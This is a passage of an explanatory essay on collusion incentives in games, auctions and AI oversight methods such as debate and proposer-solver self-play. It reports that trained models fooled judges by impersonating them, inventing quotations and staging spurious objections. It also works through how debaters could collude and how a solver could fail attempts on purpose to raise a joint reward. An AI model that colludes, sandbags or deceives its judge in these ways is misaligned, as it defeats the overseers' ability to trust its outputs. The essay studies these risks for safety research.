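A league that only evaluates finished models has to penalise their developers. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, penalises teams for plagiarism in its simulated football league. Under the 2026 rules, organisers who suspect plagiarism may inspect a team's source code and programs, and they disqualify and ban a team found guilty. Inspection could also help against collusion. If it raised the detection rate from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed in the earlier example would fall from 3,000 to 600.

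## When does a zero-sum score make collusion pointless?

An organiser needs penalties only where collusion pays, and between two players who share a fixed total it doesn't. Suppose a match divides T points between A and B, so that in every possible outcome their payoffs satisfy

a + b = T.

If the scores of two agents, A and B, always add up to a fixed total T, no joint plan can change their expected total, even if the plan involves tossing coins. Any points A gains therefore come from B. A bribe can't make both better off, because the most A would pay for extra points is the least B would accept for giving them up. In a zero-sum game T is 0, but the argument works for any fixed total.

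This shows that the pair gains nothing by colluding, but not that it would lose anything. Two entries from one developer whose only goal is their combined score would have no reason to prefer competing over tossing a coin to decide the winner.

### Can both players stop trying?

A zero-sum score may also leave out something the players care about, such as effort. Suppose winning is worth 1, trying lowers a player's payoff by 0.2, and two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. If only one tries, it wins. Each player's expected payoff is 0.3 if both try and 0.5 if neither does, so both do better if neither tries.

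| | B tries | B idles |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries** | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8, 0 |
| **A idles** | 0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The players save 0.4 between them by idling together. The economist Bengt Holmström suggested in 1982 that ranking workers against each other might discourage collusion because it creates a zero-sum game. In *Method and Apparatus for Preventing Oligopoly Collusion*, a patent for a way of paying managers, Lundgren (2006) objected that such a game is zero-sum only in income, so the workers might still agree to work less.

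The agreement is unstable, though, because either player can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by breaking it. If effort doesn't lower a player's payoff, the pair gains nothing by idling, and a player that breaks the agreement still gains half the prize. Effort lowers a model's reward in training only if the reward includes a penalty for it, such as a penalty for long answers.

The truce can last if neither side can win by breaking it, as in a chess position where neither player can force a win. Repeated meetings can also sustain it, just as they sustain favours. The temptation to break it matters only if the two sides can act separately, which is doubtful in self-play with a single model.

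### Three players and the empty core

With a third player, two players can take from the third even if the total is fixed. Suppose three players divide a prize of 1 by majority vote. Whatever the split, the two with the smallest shares have at most 2/3 between them, and they can vote themselves the whole prize. Starting from equal thirds, A and B can take 1/2 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 2/3 and keep 1/3, which is better for both of them. A can respond by offering C an equal split, and so on without end.

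Game theorists say that a game like this has an empty core. Let v(S) be the most that a coalition S can guarantee itself. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) defines the core as the set of divisions of the total that give every coalition S at least v(S). In the majority game, such a division would have to give each pair at least 1. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 3. That sum counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 3/2 in total, but they have only 1.

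Every constant-sum game in which coalitions matter has an empty core. Coalitions matter if at least one of them can guarantee more than its members could guarantee separately. To see why, treat a coalition and everyone outside it as two players sharing the fixed total T. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives

v(S) + v(everyone else) = T.

In any division in the core, player i must receive at least v(i), and the others together must receive at least T − v(i), which leaves at most v(i) for player i. Every player therefore receives exactly v(i). A coalition that can guarantee more than the sum of its members' separate amounts would then receive too little, so no division is in the core if such a coalition exists.

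With two players, the only coalition is the pair, and it can guarantee T. The amounts the players can guarantee separately already add up to T, since v(A) + v(B) = T. Going from two players to three can matter even when the total varies. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) studies games in which players move forever and care about their average payoff. In these games, the core is never empty with one or two players, but it can be empty with three or more.

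If the core is empty, then however honest play divides the total, some coalition can guarantee itself more than its members would get from that division. The circle of A, B and C is a form of the majority game because any pair can secure the whole prize.

Win-share scoring avoids the problem because it divides the league into separate two-player games, each worth one win. As long as no match affects another, a coalition can't guarantee itself more wins than its members could guarantee separately.

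Giving one player a veto does not help much. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, shows that when every coalition wins either everything or nothing, no division of the prize is stable (the core is empty) unless some player has a veto. But if the total is also fixed, a player with a veto can take the whole prize alone.

Collusion can be unstable even when players can't bribe one another. *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* gives an example with three possible pairs. If X and Y work together, X gets 2 and Y gets 1. If Y and Z do, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1. If Z and X do, Z gets 2 and X gets 1. If the player left out gets nothing, it can always offer to work with the partner who is getting 1, who would then get 2, while the player who was left out would get 1.

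### Collusion at the poker table

Poker is zero-sum, since every chip one player wins comes from another. In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) trained programs to collude in a shortened, three-player version of Texas Hold'em. The programs used only legal moves and did not cheat, as the researchers define it, by showing each other their cards. A colluder might, for instance, raise whenever its partner raises, whatever cards it holds, so that the third player has to pay more or fold.

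Mazrooei and colleagues created the colluders by changing each partner's payoff to its own winnings plus 0.9 times the other partner's. A learning algorithm then found strategies by playing this altered game against itself. A player with that payoff gives up a chip if its partner gains more than 1.11 chips, which corresponds to a selfishness parameter of about 0.11. Against a program that did not collude, the partners gained an average of 53 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. The researchers consider this enough for a human professional to make a steady profit.

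They then tried to detect the colluders without giving the detector a description of collusion. The detector estimates every player's expected winnings before and after each decision and attributes the change to whoever made the decision. Their worked example includes these figures for A and B.

| | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's decisions | −3 | +8 | −5 |
| B's decisions | +13 | −6 | −7 |

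Each row adds up to zero because the game is zero-sum. A and B each hurt themselves and helped the other, and their decisions gained the pair 12 in total. The detector can use this total as a measure of suspicion, or it can add up how much better each player treats its partner than the outsider, which here gives (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33.

Mazrooei and colleagues tested both scores on 14 programs, half of them strong players and half weak. Every possible trio played a million hands. Among the 91 pairs, the two that were colluding always ranked in the top four. One consisted of weak players who lost money overall, but less than similar players who did not collude, so a search for unusually large winners would have missed them.

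The other high-ranking pairs included programs that treated a neighbour as their partner, no matter who it was. One such pair scored higher than the strong colluders on the second measure. The detector can therefore help decide whom to investigate, but it cannot prove that two players have an agreement. Slany and Kienreich had the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma contest.

Detection also takes a lot of data. The real colluders still ranked in the top four with 100,000 hands per trio, but each pair played with 12 different third players, for a total of 1.2 million hands per pair. A professional who plays 400,000 hands a year would need three years to play that many, always with the same partner at the table. Programs can play them much faster.

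### When the score is zero-sum but the players' interests are not

Two finalists can also have a reason to collude if one player's win brings in money from outside the game. In June 2025, Jesse Yaginuma and James Carroll were the last two players in a World Series of Poker event. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP nullifies result of ‘Millionaire Maker’ event after investigation* (2025), first prize was $1,255,180 and second prize was $1,012,320. A rival poker company had promised Yaginuma another $1 million if he won.

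| Winner | Carroll receives | Yaginuma receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | $1,255,180 | $1,012,320 | $2,267,500 |
| Yaginuma | $1,012,320 | $2,255,180 | $3,267,500 |

Carroll began the final with nine times as many chips. If that gave him a 90% chance of winning, losing on purpose would have cost him about $219,000 on average and gained Yaginuma about $1.12 million. Any payment from Yaginuma to Carroll between those amounts would have left both better off.

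Yaginuma came back to win. Viewers suspected that Carroll had let him win, but Yaginuma said they had made no deal before the final. The organisers investigated, declared no winner and split the remaining prize money between the two, but the rival company still paid the bonus.

The organisers have since changed the rules. A player who accepts an outside payment based on a result now forfeits all prize money from the tournament, according to Card Player's *2026 World Series Of Poker Rule Change Seeks To Eliminate ClubWPT Gold* (2026). Under that rule, the $1 million bonus would not have been worth taking in this event, but if the first prize were smaller, a winner could still profit by taking the bonus and giving up the prize.

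A payment between the players leaves the total unchanged, but it can make a deal possible if they value winning differently. If a title is worth 300 to one player and 100 to the other, the first can buy it for 200 and both gain, even though the score is zero-sum. Players who will meet again can also gain by trading wins when one of them needs a win more on one occasion than on another, as the sumo wrestlers did.

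A shared owner can remove the conflict between two players by pooling their rewards, because neither has any reason to win if each receives half of a fixed total. *Competition within firms* (Bruttel and Schudy, 2017) reports an experiment in which four subsidiaries of one parent firm sold in the same market and the parent decided how to distribute the profits. Subsidiaries whose parent shared profits equally came close to full collusion. Almost half of the parents used a proportional sharing rule instead. The total in this market was not fixed, so collusion also raised the group's profits, but the experiment shows that how an owner divides rewards affects how hard its own entries compete.

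Players may also care about what happens after the game. Two models might both want a developer to deploy one of them, or to avoid retraining either, whatever their scores. A zero-sum reward fixes the total number of points, so it makes collusion between two players pointless only if points are all they want.

### Absolute and relative scores

Models that are scored only on their own answers have no reason to compete. Suppose models A and B each know the answers to six of ten questions, including two that the other doesn't know. An absolute score is the number of questions a model answers correctly, and a relative score is that number minus the other model's.

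| | Absolute scores of A and B | Relative scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Only A shares | 6, 8 | −2, +2 |
| Both share | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |

Under absolute scoring, agent A can share with agent B without lowering its own score, so sharing raises the pair's total. Relative scoring removes this gain because helping B lowers A's score, and if they both share, neither score changes.

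Lundgren's patent applies this idea to managers, whose pay would depend on their firm's profit minus a weighted average of its rivals' profits. If all the firms raised their prices together, their profits would rise but their managers' pay would not.

A zero-sum score makes collusion pointless only when all the scored models collude. If a third model, C, also knows six answers, and each model's score is its own count minus the average of the other two, A and B can gain by sharing answers with each other but not with C. Their scores each rise from 0 to 1, and C's falls from 0 to −2.

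The formula must also reward a lead by as much as it penalizes an equal deficit. Lundgren allows pay to be any increasing function of relative profit, but some such functions make collusion profitable again. For example, if scores can't fall below zero, two players get a combined score of zero from a tie but 10 from a ten-point win, so they can raise their combined score by arranging lopsided results. A developer who clips negative training rewards to zero creates the same incentive.

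Making scores only partly relative deters collusion less than one might expect. *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes* (Guigou and de Lamirande, 2015) analyses two firms that meet repeatedly and can restrict output to keep prices high. Each manager is paid their own firm's profit minus a fraction of the rival's. If either manager breaks the agreement, both compete from then on. The paper gives a formula for the lowest q at which collusion can last, where q, as before, is the value today of one unit of benefit expected at the next meeting.

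| Fraction of the rival's profit subtracted | Lowest q at which collusion can last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 1 |

Subtracting a larger fraction of the rival's profit makes breaking the agreement more tempting, since the manager also gains from the rival's loss. But it also makes the competition that follows more damaging, which partly offsets the temptation. Collusion is easier when the two managers' fractions are unequal. With fractions of 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.58, compared with 0.61 when both are 0.5.

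A drawback of relative scoring is that a model gains as much by spoiling a rival's answer as by improving its own, and it has no reason to offer help that the developer would welcome.

### Prices that ignore the bids

Auctions have a closely related impossibility result. Suppose two bidders value an item at 100 and 90, and the highest bidder wins it and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, the winner pays 90 and gains 10. If the second bidder bids 0 instead, the winner pays nothing and gains 100, which the two can share.

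In *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, Goldberg and Hartline (2004) asked which auctions prevent a coalition from gaining by bidding falsely, even if its members can pay each other. They proved that preventing this even for pairs of bidders requires posted prices, meaning that the seller offers each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it price, possibly random, that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. James Schummer had earlier proved a similar result for auctions without randomness.

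Posted prices prevent collusion because no bidder can affect what a partner pays or receives. To see why nothing else does, suppose bidder I, whose true value is 50, can help a partner, bidder J, by bidding 60, and that this raises I's chance of winning from 0 to 1. The false bid costs bidder I at most 10, so J must gain no more than 10, or the pair would profit.

Suppose we divide the change into ten steps of 1. The auction must also be safe for a bidder whose true value lies at the start of any step. During that step, such a bidder loses at most 1 times the increase in its chance of winning, and J's gain can't exceed this loss. The ten increases add up to 1, so J's total gain is at most 1. With a thousand steps, it is at most 0.01. Because we can use as many steps as we like, J can't gain at all. The same argument in reverse shows that J can't lose either.

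Posted prices are expensive for a seller who doesn't know what bidders will pay. Goldberg and Hartline showed that if bids can range from 1 to h and the seller has enough copies for everyone, posted prices can't guarantee more than 1/ln h of the profit from the best single price. When h is 1,000, that is about a seventh. When there is only one item, posted prices can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the value of an ideal allocation. A seller who gives a lone keen bidder a good chance of buying must give every bidder the same chance when many are keen, and will then sell the item more than once. Win-share scoring has a similar drawback in tournaments, since it gives an undefeated entrant in a field of n only 2/n of the prize.

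A weaker guarantee, that no coalition can help one member without hurting another, allows far better auctions but offers little protection. Goldberg and Hartline give an example in which a hundred people can share a cost of $100. One values the product at $100, 98 value it at $1, and the last values it at $0.99. The rule sells to the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost. If everyone is honest, only the first person buys, for $100. If the last person claims a value of $1, all hundred buy for $1 each. The last person then loses one cent, and the first gains $99. The last person would refuse to lie only with a selfishness parameter of at least 9,899.

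Goldberg and Hartline's own remedy is to allow a small chance that collusion is profitable. Their auctions set prices using a rough count of how many people bid above a certain amount, rounded to a randomly placed grid. A few colluders can change the exact count slightly, but this rarely changes the rounded count. When the seller has k units, the chance that a coalition of t bidders can profit is roughly proportional to t/k. The method works well when colluders are a small part of a large group, but it works badly in a league of ten models.

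*Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) studies the fees that people pay to have transactions recorded on a blockchain. It considers only deals that colluders would actually accept, meaning those that benefit every participant and give none of them a reason to cheat. Even under this weaker requirement, the single-bidder schemes that resist collusion and reward honest bids are again exactly posted prices, as long as the price is not too high.

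For AI models, the nearest equivalent of a posted price is a pass mark that the developer sets in advance and no participant can influence. This prevents models from colluding through the scoring rule, but the score is still absolute, so they can gain by sharing answers. To stop this, the developer would have to keep them apart during the test, which is impossible in formats such as debate that require them to interact.

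## Does debate training keep the debaters opposed?

Debate training relies on the reward to keep two models opposed. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The models argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner. They choose their own positions and may defend the same answer. A debater only has to expose one flaw in its opponent's case, so the judge can settle a large question by checking a small part of it.

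*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model submits a long piece of code, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows step by step until it depends on which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

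In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed a simple version of debate as a zero-sum game. Each debater gives a number between 0 and 1 as its answer, then they take turns revealing facts to the judge. A debater's payoff is the distance from the judge's final estimate to the opponent's answer, minus the distance from that estimate to its own answer.

| Answers | First debater's payoff | Second debater's payoff |
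|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The score is constant-sum, meaning the total never changes, so two debaters that both answer 0.3 do as well as two that tell the truth. But either of them could gain 0.5 by switching to 0.8, which gives each a reason to break the arrangement.

Kovařík and Carey proved that debate leads to the truth if the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal, because either debater can then reveal them all. This requires only one of the debaters to try to win. They also warn that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may have an incentive to collaborate at the expense of accuracy.

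### What the theorems guarantee

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate between perfect players with unlimited computing power could let a judge with little time settle extremely hard problems. In 2020 Barnes described how, when debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither side can find the false one. The honest debater may know there is an error and still lose because it can't locate the error.

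Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, addresses this problem. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither model can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins, so a prover no longer benefits from hiding an error where nobody can find it.

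Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can always win if it can divide the question into solvable subclaims and the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in their probabilities. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. In July 2026 they corrected the main theorem because the first version defined the condition about tiny changes incorrectly.

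The estimator's guarantee is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. The right estimates can therefore depend in complicated ways on how the prover plays. In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a protocol without this drawback in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

Suppose that a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and the first debater says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half of the papers support it, so the debater has misdescribed at least a sixth of them. The second debater picks one paper at random from the alleged two-thirds. Its chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least

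(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

With 16 such picks, it would find at least one 99% of the time. If the first debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could reverse the majority. The second debater can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the first debater loses immediately.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, a single run exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/64, so the organiser has to repeat the debate many times.

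Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. If the claim is true and has a suitable breakdown into subclaims, an honest first debater always wins. If the claim is false, an honest second debater will almost certainly win over enough runs. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training.

But a dominant strategy is only best for a player acting alone, so two players may still gain by deviating together. Honesty was also dominant when two models graded each other's essays, yet they could do better by inflating the marks together. In this protocol, the second debater can protect a false claim by always picking a paper that does support it. The second debater loses reward, but the first gains the same amount.

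Replacing the second debater with ordinary software may remove this opening, because the first debater would have nobody to collude with. The second debater only has to calculate how often to pick each subclaim, using a rule for combining subclaims that everybody accepted beforehand, and then draw one at random with those probabilities. It can do this without working out which subclaim is false.

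### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to win debates about short stories that the judge couldn't read. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the gain in the judge's accuracy at about 4%.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using it both as the solver, which wrote a solution, and as the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) that didn't change during training, voted eight times on each debate. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic's was the remaining share,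 so six votes out of eight for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers but, except in one comparison run, used them only to measure accuracy. The table shows the best accuracy each kind of training reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
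| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth, a small gain of two percentage points. The more important result is that, without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after the peak while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to fool the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

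With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

The debaters remained opposed. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this because a critic that confirms a solution gets almost no reward. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and to complain about ambiguities in the wording of the problem.

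Kenton and colleagues checked whether the debaters were competing by matching solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. A stable win rate alone would not have shown this, because it can occur when both players improve or when both stop trying. Later solvers did better against a given critic during roughly the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against a given solver during the first quarter. After that, neither side clearly improved.

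The critic also had to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs with a separate, fixed critic, or with rules that allowed draws, training did no better than with no critic.

### When the critic fools the judge

Without a length limit, the critic's arguments grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe long criticisms. Accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. They think players will probably fool the judge in ways like this unless the rules restrict them.

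This is the opposite of collusion, since the critic was competing too well. A constant-sum reward can't ensure that the better argument wins. The critic also has an advantage because it speaks second and can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solution has to withstand any attack.

The limits have a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. But even at that length, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different model and also saw solvers become more accurate while critics fooled the judge with spurious objections.

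Matters got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of this. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a reply was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no reply, but the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

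A harder problem arises when the judge and both debaters miss the same kinds of errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3 models learned by self-play to satisfy an AI judge on school mathematics. In runs designed to keep accuracy low, the share of answers the judge passed rose from about 72% to 94%. The paper argues that a stronger or more varied judge wouldn't catch these errors, because judges without an answer key share the weakness.

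A critic helps only if it can find an error and convince the judge that it is real. Kenton and colleagues tested these two abilities separately by training the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A critic may therefore learn to leave out a real error because the judge never accepts that objection. This would look like the critic protecting the solver, even though the two have no arrangement and the critic is only maximizing its own reward.

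### Why training has to start early

Kenton and colleagues also trained models with instructions to mislead. They told the solver to give wrong answers, and in some runs they told the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict. When both instructions applied, the two roles started out on the same side, because the critic was supposed to defend the solver's wrong answer.

The reward worked against this plan, because a critic gets nothing for convincing the judge that the solver is right. The solver learned to ignore its instruction and solve the problems instead. With the weakened judge, accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as in ordinary debates. But the critic kept inventing errors in correct solutions, and the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

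This is the closest the experiment came to testing collusion, and Kenton and colleagues describe it as a relatively mild test. Training can easily remove the effect of an instruction in a prompt, but a model that had already learned to cooperate with its opponent might behave differently.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, acknowledge this limit. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and models that are already misaligned "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They propose starting with models that don't yet collude and training them in a way that discourages small steps towards collusion. They would use debate to monitor finished models only after such training.

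The order matters because training can only reinforce what a model does. A critic that sometimes exposes an error receives a high reward and becomes more likely to do so again, but if it never exposes one, even a very large reward for doing so has no effect.

The same gap appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained model is safe. The argument puts an upper limit on the share of harmful outputs, provided the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet has a robust way to ensure this. One of their ideas is to freeze the solver and keep training the critic against it. If the solver's reward barely falls, that is evidence that the solver wasn't avoiding better strategies.

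The same procedure might reveal a critic that had been going easy on the solver, because the solver's reward would drop once the critic started trying. But if the critic's leniency survived the extra training, the test would miss it. Starting again with a critic from an unrelated model would be a better check.

### What if agreement pays?

A critic that receives 1 − r has to attack every solution, including correct ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic decide whether to agree with the solver. They compared debate with a format in which only the solver argues its case, using five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic problems. Debate made the judge's verdicts more accurate for three of the pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference for the other two. It helped only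 when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

In the three successful pairs, the judge ended up almost exactly as accurate as the critic. This helps when the critic is honest, but it suggests that a critic that endorsed wrong answers would lead the judge to accept them. The experiment can't show whether a critic would learn to do this, because Elasky and colleagues tested only the labelling of answers and trained no debaters.

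One proposal for training is a mixed-sum payoff. If the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree and are right, neither gains or loses. If they agree and are wrong, both lose. The table gives the pair's total payoff under this scheme and two others. For the mixed-sum scheme, it assumes that winning a dispute is worth 1 and that losing one or sharing an error is worth −1. The last row assumes that each debater gets 1 for agreeing.

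| Payoff | Debaters disagree | They agree and the judge accepts | They agree and the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed-sum | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Reward for consensus | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The advantage of the mixed-sum payoff is that a critic no longer loses by confirming a correct answer. But the debaters' combined payoff now varies, which gives them a reason to collude. Two debaters that honestly agree risk a combined loss of 2, while two that stage a dispute always break even as a pair. They could take turns losing, and the judge would hear objections that neither of them believed.

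A critic may also keep quiet about an error without any arrangement with the solver. Suppose the solver's answer is wrong, and the judge would reject it 40% of the time if the critic objected but only 10% if the critic agreed.

| Critic's choice | Expected reward, constant-sum | Expected reward, mixed-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| Agree | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In this example, a debater does better by speaking up under the constant-sum reward but by staying silent under the mixed-sum reward. A larger penalty for shared error would correct that incentive, but it would also increase the reward for staging disputes. Without an answer key, the developer can penalise only the shared errors that the judge notices.

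An earlier paper, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, proposes taking 2 points from a debater whose argument the judge rejects and giving 1 to the opponent. If the debate is likely enough to continue, a false argument will soon be defeated, so a debater does better by conceding honestly. But each rejection lowers the pair's combined score by 1 point, which gives two debaters a reason to agree never to challenge each other.

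*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes debate fully collaborative. In its method, ColMAD, both debaters share the goal of giving the judge new and truthful information. Each supplies evidence the other has missed, accepts the other's good points and states how confident it is. Chen and colleagues compared ColMAD with competitive and consensus-seeking debate on finding errors in AI-written answers, using six pairs of models. Only ColMAD did better on average than the stronger model working alone. Competitive debate lowered scores by 14 to 45 points for four of the six pairs, on a 100-point scale that gives most weight to finding every error. Consensus-seeking debate tended to fail when a strong model gave up a correct view to agree with a weaker one.

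Those debaters followed instructions and received no rewards, so the result doesn't show what they would learn in training. The reward in the theory is the amount of information a message gives about the true answer, which a developer can't calculate without knowing that answer. A developer might instead reward both debaters for the judge's confidence. Even wholly selfish debaters would then collude, because both would gain from convincing the judge of anything and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

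Chen and colleagues also proved that the best equilibrium of collaborative debate is never worse for the judge than the worst equilibrium of competitive debate. This result shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee useful arguments, but it doesn't show that cooperation does.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger theoretical case for cooperation. Earlier theorems assume that the debaters know how the judge decides, but here they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. In some cases, opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes. This is plausible partly because a debater trying to win has no incentive to ask the questions that would teach its opponent most about the judge. But the result assumes that cooperating debaters want the correct answer, which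 a developer worried about collusion can't take for granted. Lechner and colleagues also found that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in what the debaters learn.

### Empty debates without collusion

Debaters can fail to inform the judge even if they don't help each other. If the judge ignores them, they have no reason to say anything useful, and the judge is right to ignore them as long as they don't. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it is the worst case in Chen and colleagues' analysis of competitive debate.

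Guan and Hou (2026) reported something similar in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper. They used prover-estimator debate to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages, and a larger model checked the final subclaims. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and training hardly changed the smallest model's behaviour.

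Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into "non-informative equilibria". It isn't collusion, because the pair gained nothing. The estimator's reward depended only on how accurate its probabilities were, and always answering 0.5 earns a mediocre score. The prover would have earned more by finding the estimator's mistakes, but it never learned to do so.

The models may not have reached an equilibrium, since a prover that has barely changed may not have learned yet. Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't only due to the size of the models, and that it reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checking among their limitations, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Google DeepMind's debaters did learn, with much larger models and a simpler format.

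A developer who sees empty debates could give each debater an unfamiliar opponent to find out whether it is holding back or has not learned to debate. It is probably holding back if it argues well against strangers but badly against its usual partner, and it has not learned to debate if it argues badly against everyone.

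## Does self-play stay competitive when one model plays both sides?

In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, one model was both solver and critic, and the constant-sum reward kept the two roles opposed. Proposer-solver self-play also has the model write its own problems. The proposer writes a task, such as a program with a bug in it. The solver attempts the task several times, and a verifier, usually ordinary software, checks each attempt. The proposer and solver are often the same network with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and only their instructions differ.

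Developers hope that the tasks will get harder as the solver improves, so that the model never runs out of useful practice. Whether this happens depends largely on how they reward the proposer.

### Three rewards for the proposer

Suppose the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a task and earns s.

| Proposer's reward | Total for the pair | The proposer earns most when |
|---|---|---|
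| s | 2s | every attempt succeeds |
| 1 − s | 1 | every attempt fails |
| 4s(1 − s) | 5s − 4s² | half the attempts succeed |

If the proposer is rewarded when the solver succeeds, both roles earn the most from trivial tasks, such as adding 1 and 1. Setting such tasks is collusion because both roles gain while the training becomes useless.

If the proposer gets its reward when the solver fails, their total reward is constant and the pair gains nothing by colluding. But a question with a wrong answer key, or one that depends on a very obscure fact, gives the proposer at least as much reward as a good hard problem. This is reward exploitation, in which one role gains from a flaw in the scoring without help from the other.

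Many developers therefore reward the proposer for tasks of intermediate difficulty. Under the formula 4s(1 − s), where s is the solver's success rate, the proposer earns nothing for trivial or impossible tasks and a full point when half the attempts succeed. The combined reward of proposer and solver then varies with s, which makes collusion possible again. If the solver earns s, the total is 5s − 4s², and a pair that maximised it would hold the success rate at 62.5%.

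A proposer that can set the difficulty freely will choose s = 0.5 even without colluding, for a combined reward of 1.5. Collusion would add only 0.0625. The pair can gain more from colluding once the solver is too strong for the proposer's tasks, for example if it can do even the hardest one 90% of the time.

| Solver's behaviour | Solver earns | Proposer earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every time (s = 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
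| Fails some attempts on purpose (s = 0.625) | 0.625 | 0.9375 | 1.5625 |

The solver loses 0.275 and the joint gain is 0.3025, so it would agree to this if its selfishness parameter λ were below 1.1. A copy's λ may well be that low.

### Why training does not usually maximise the total

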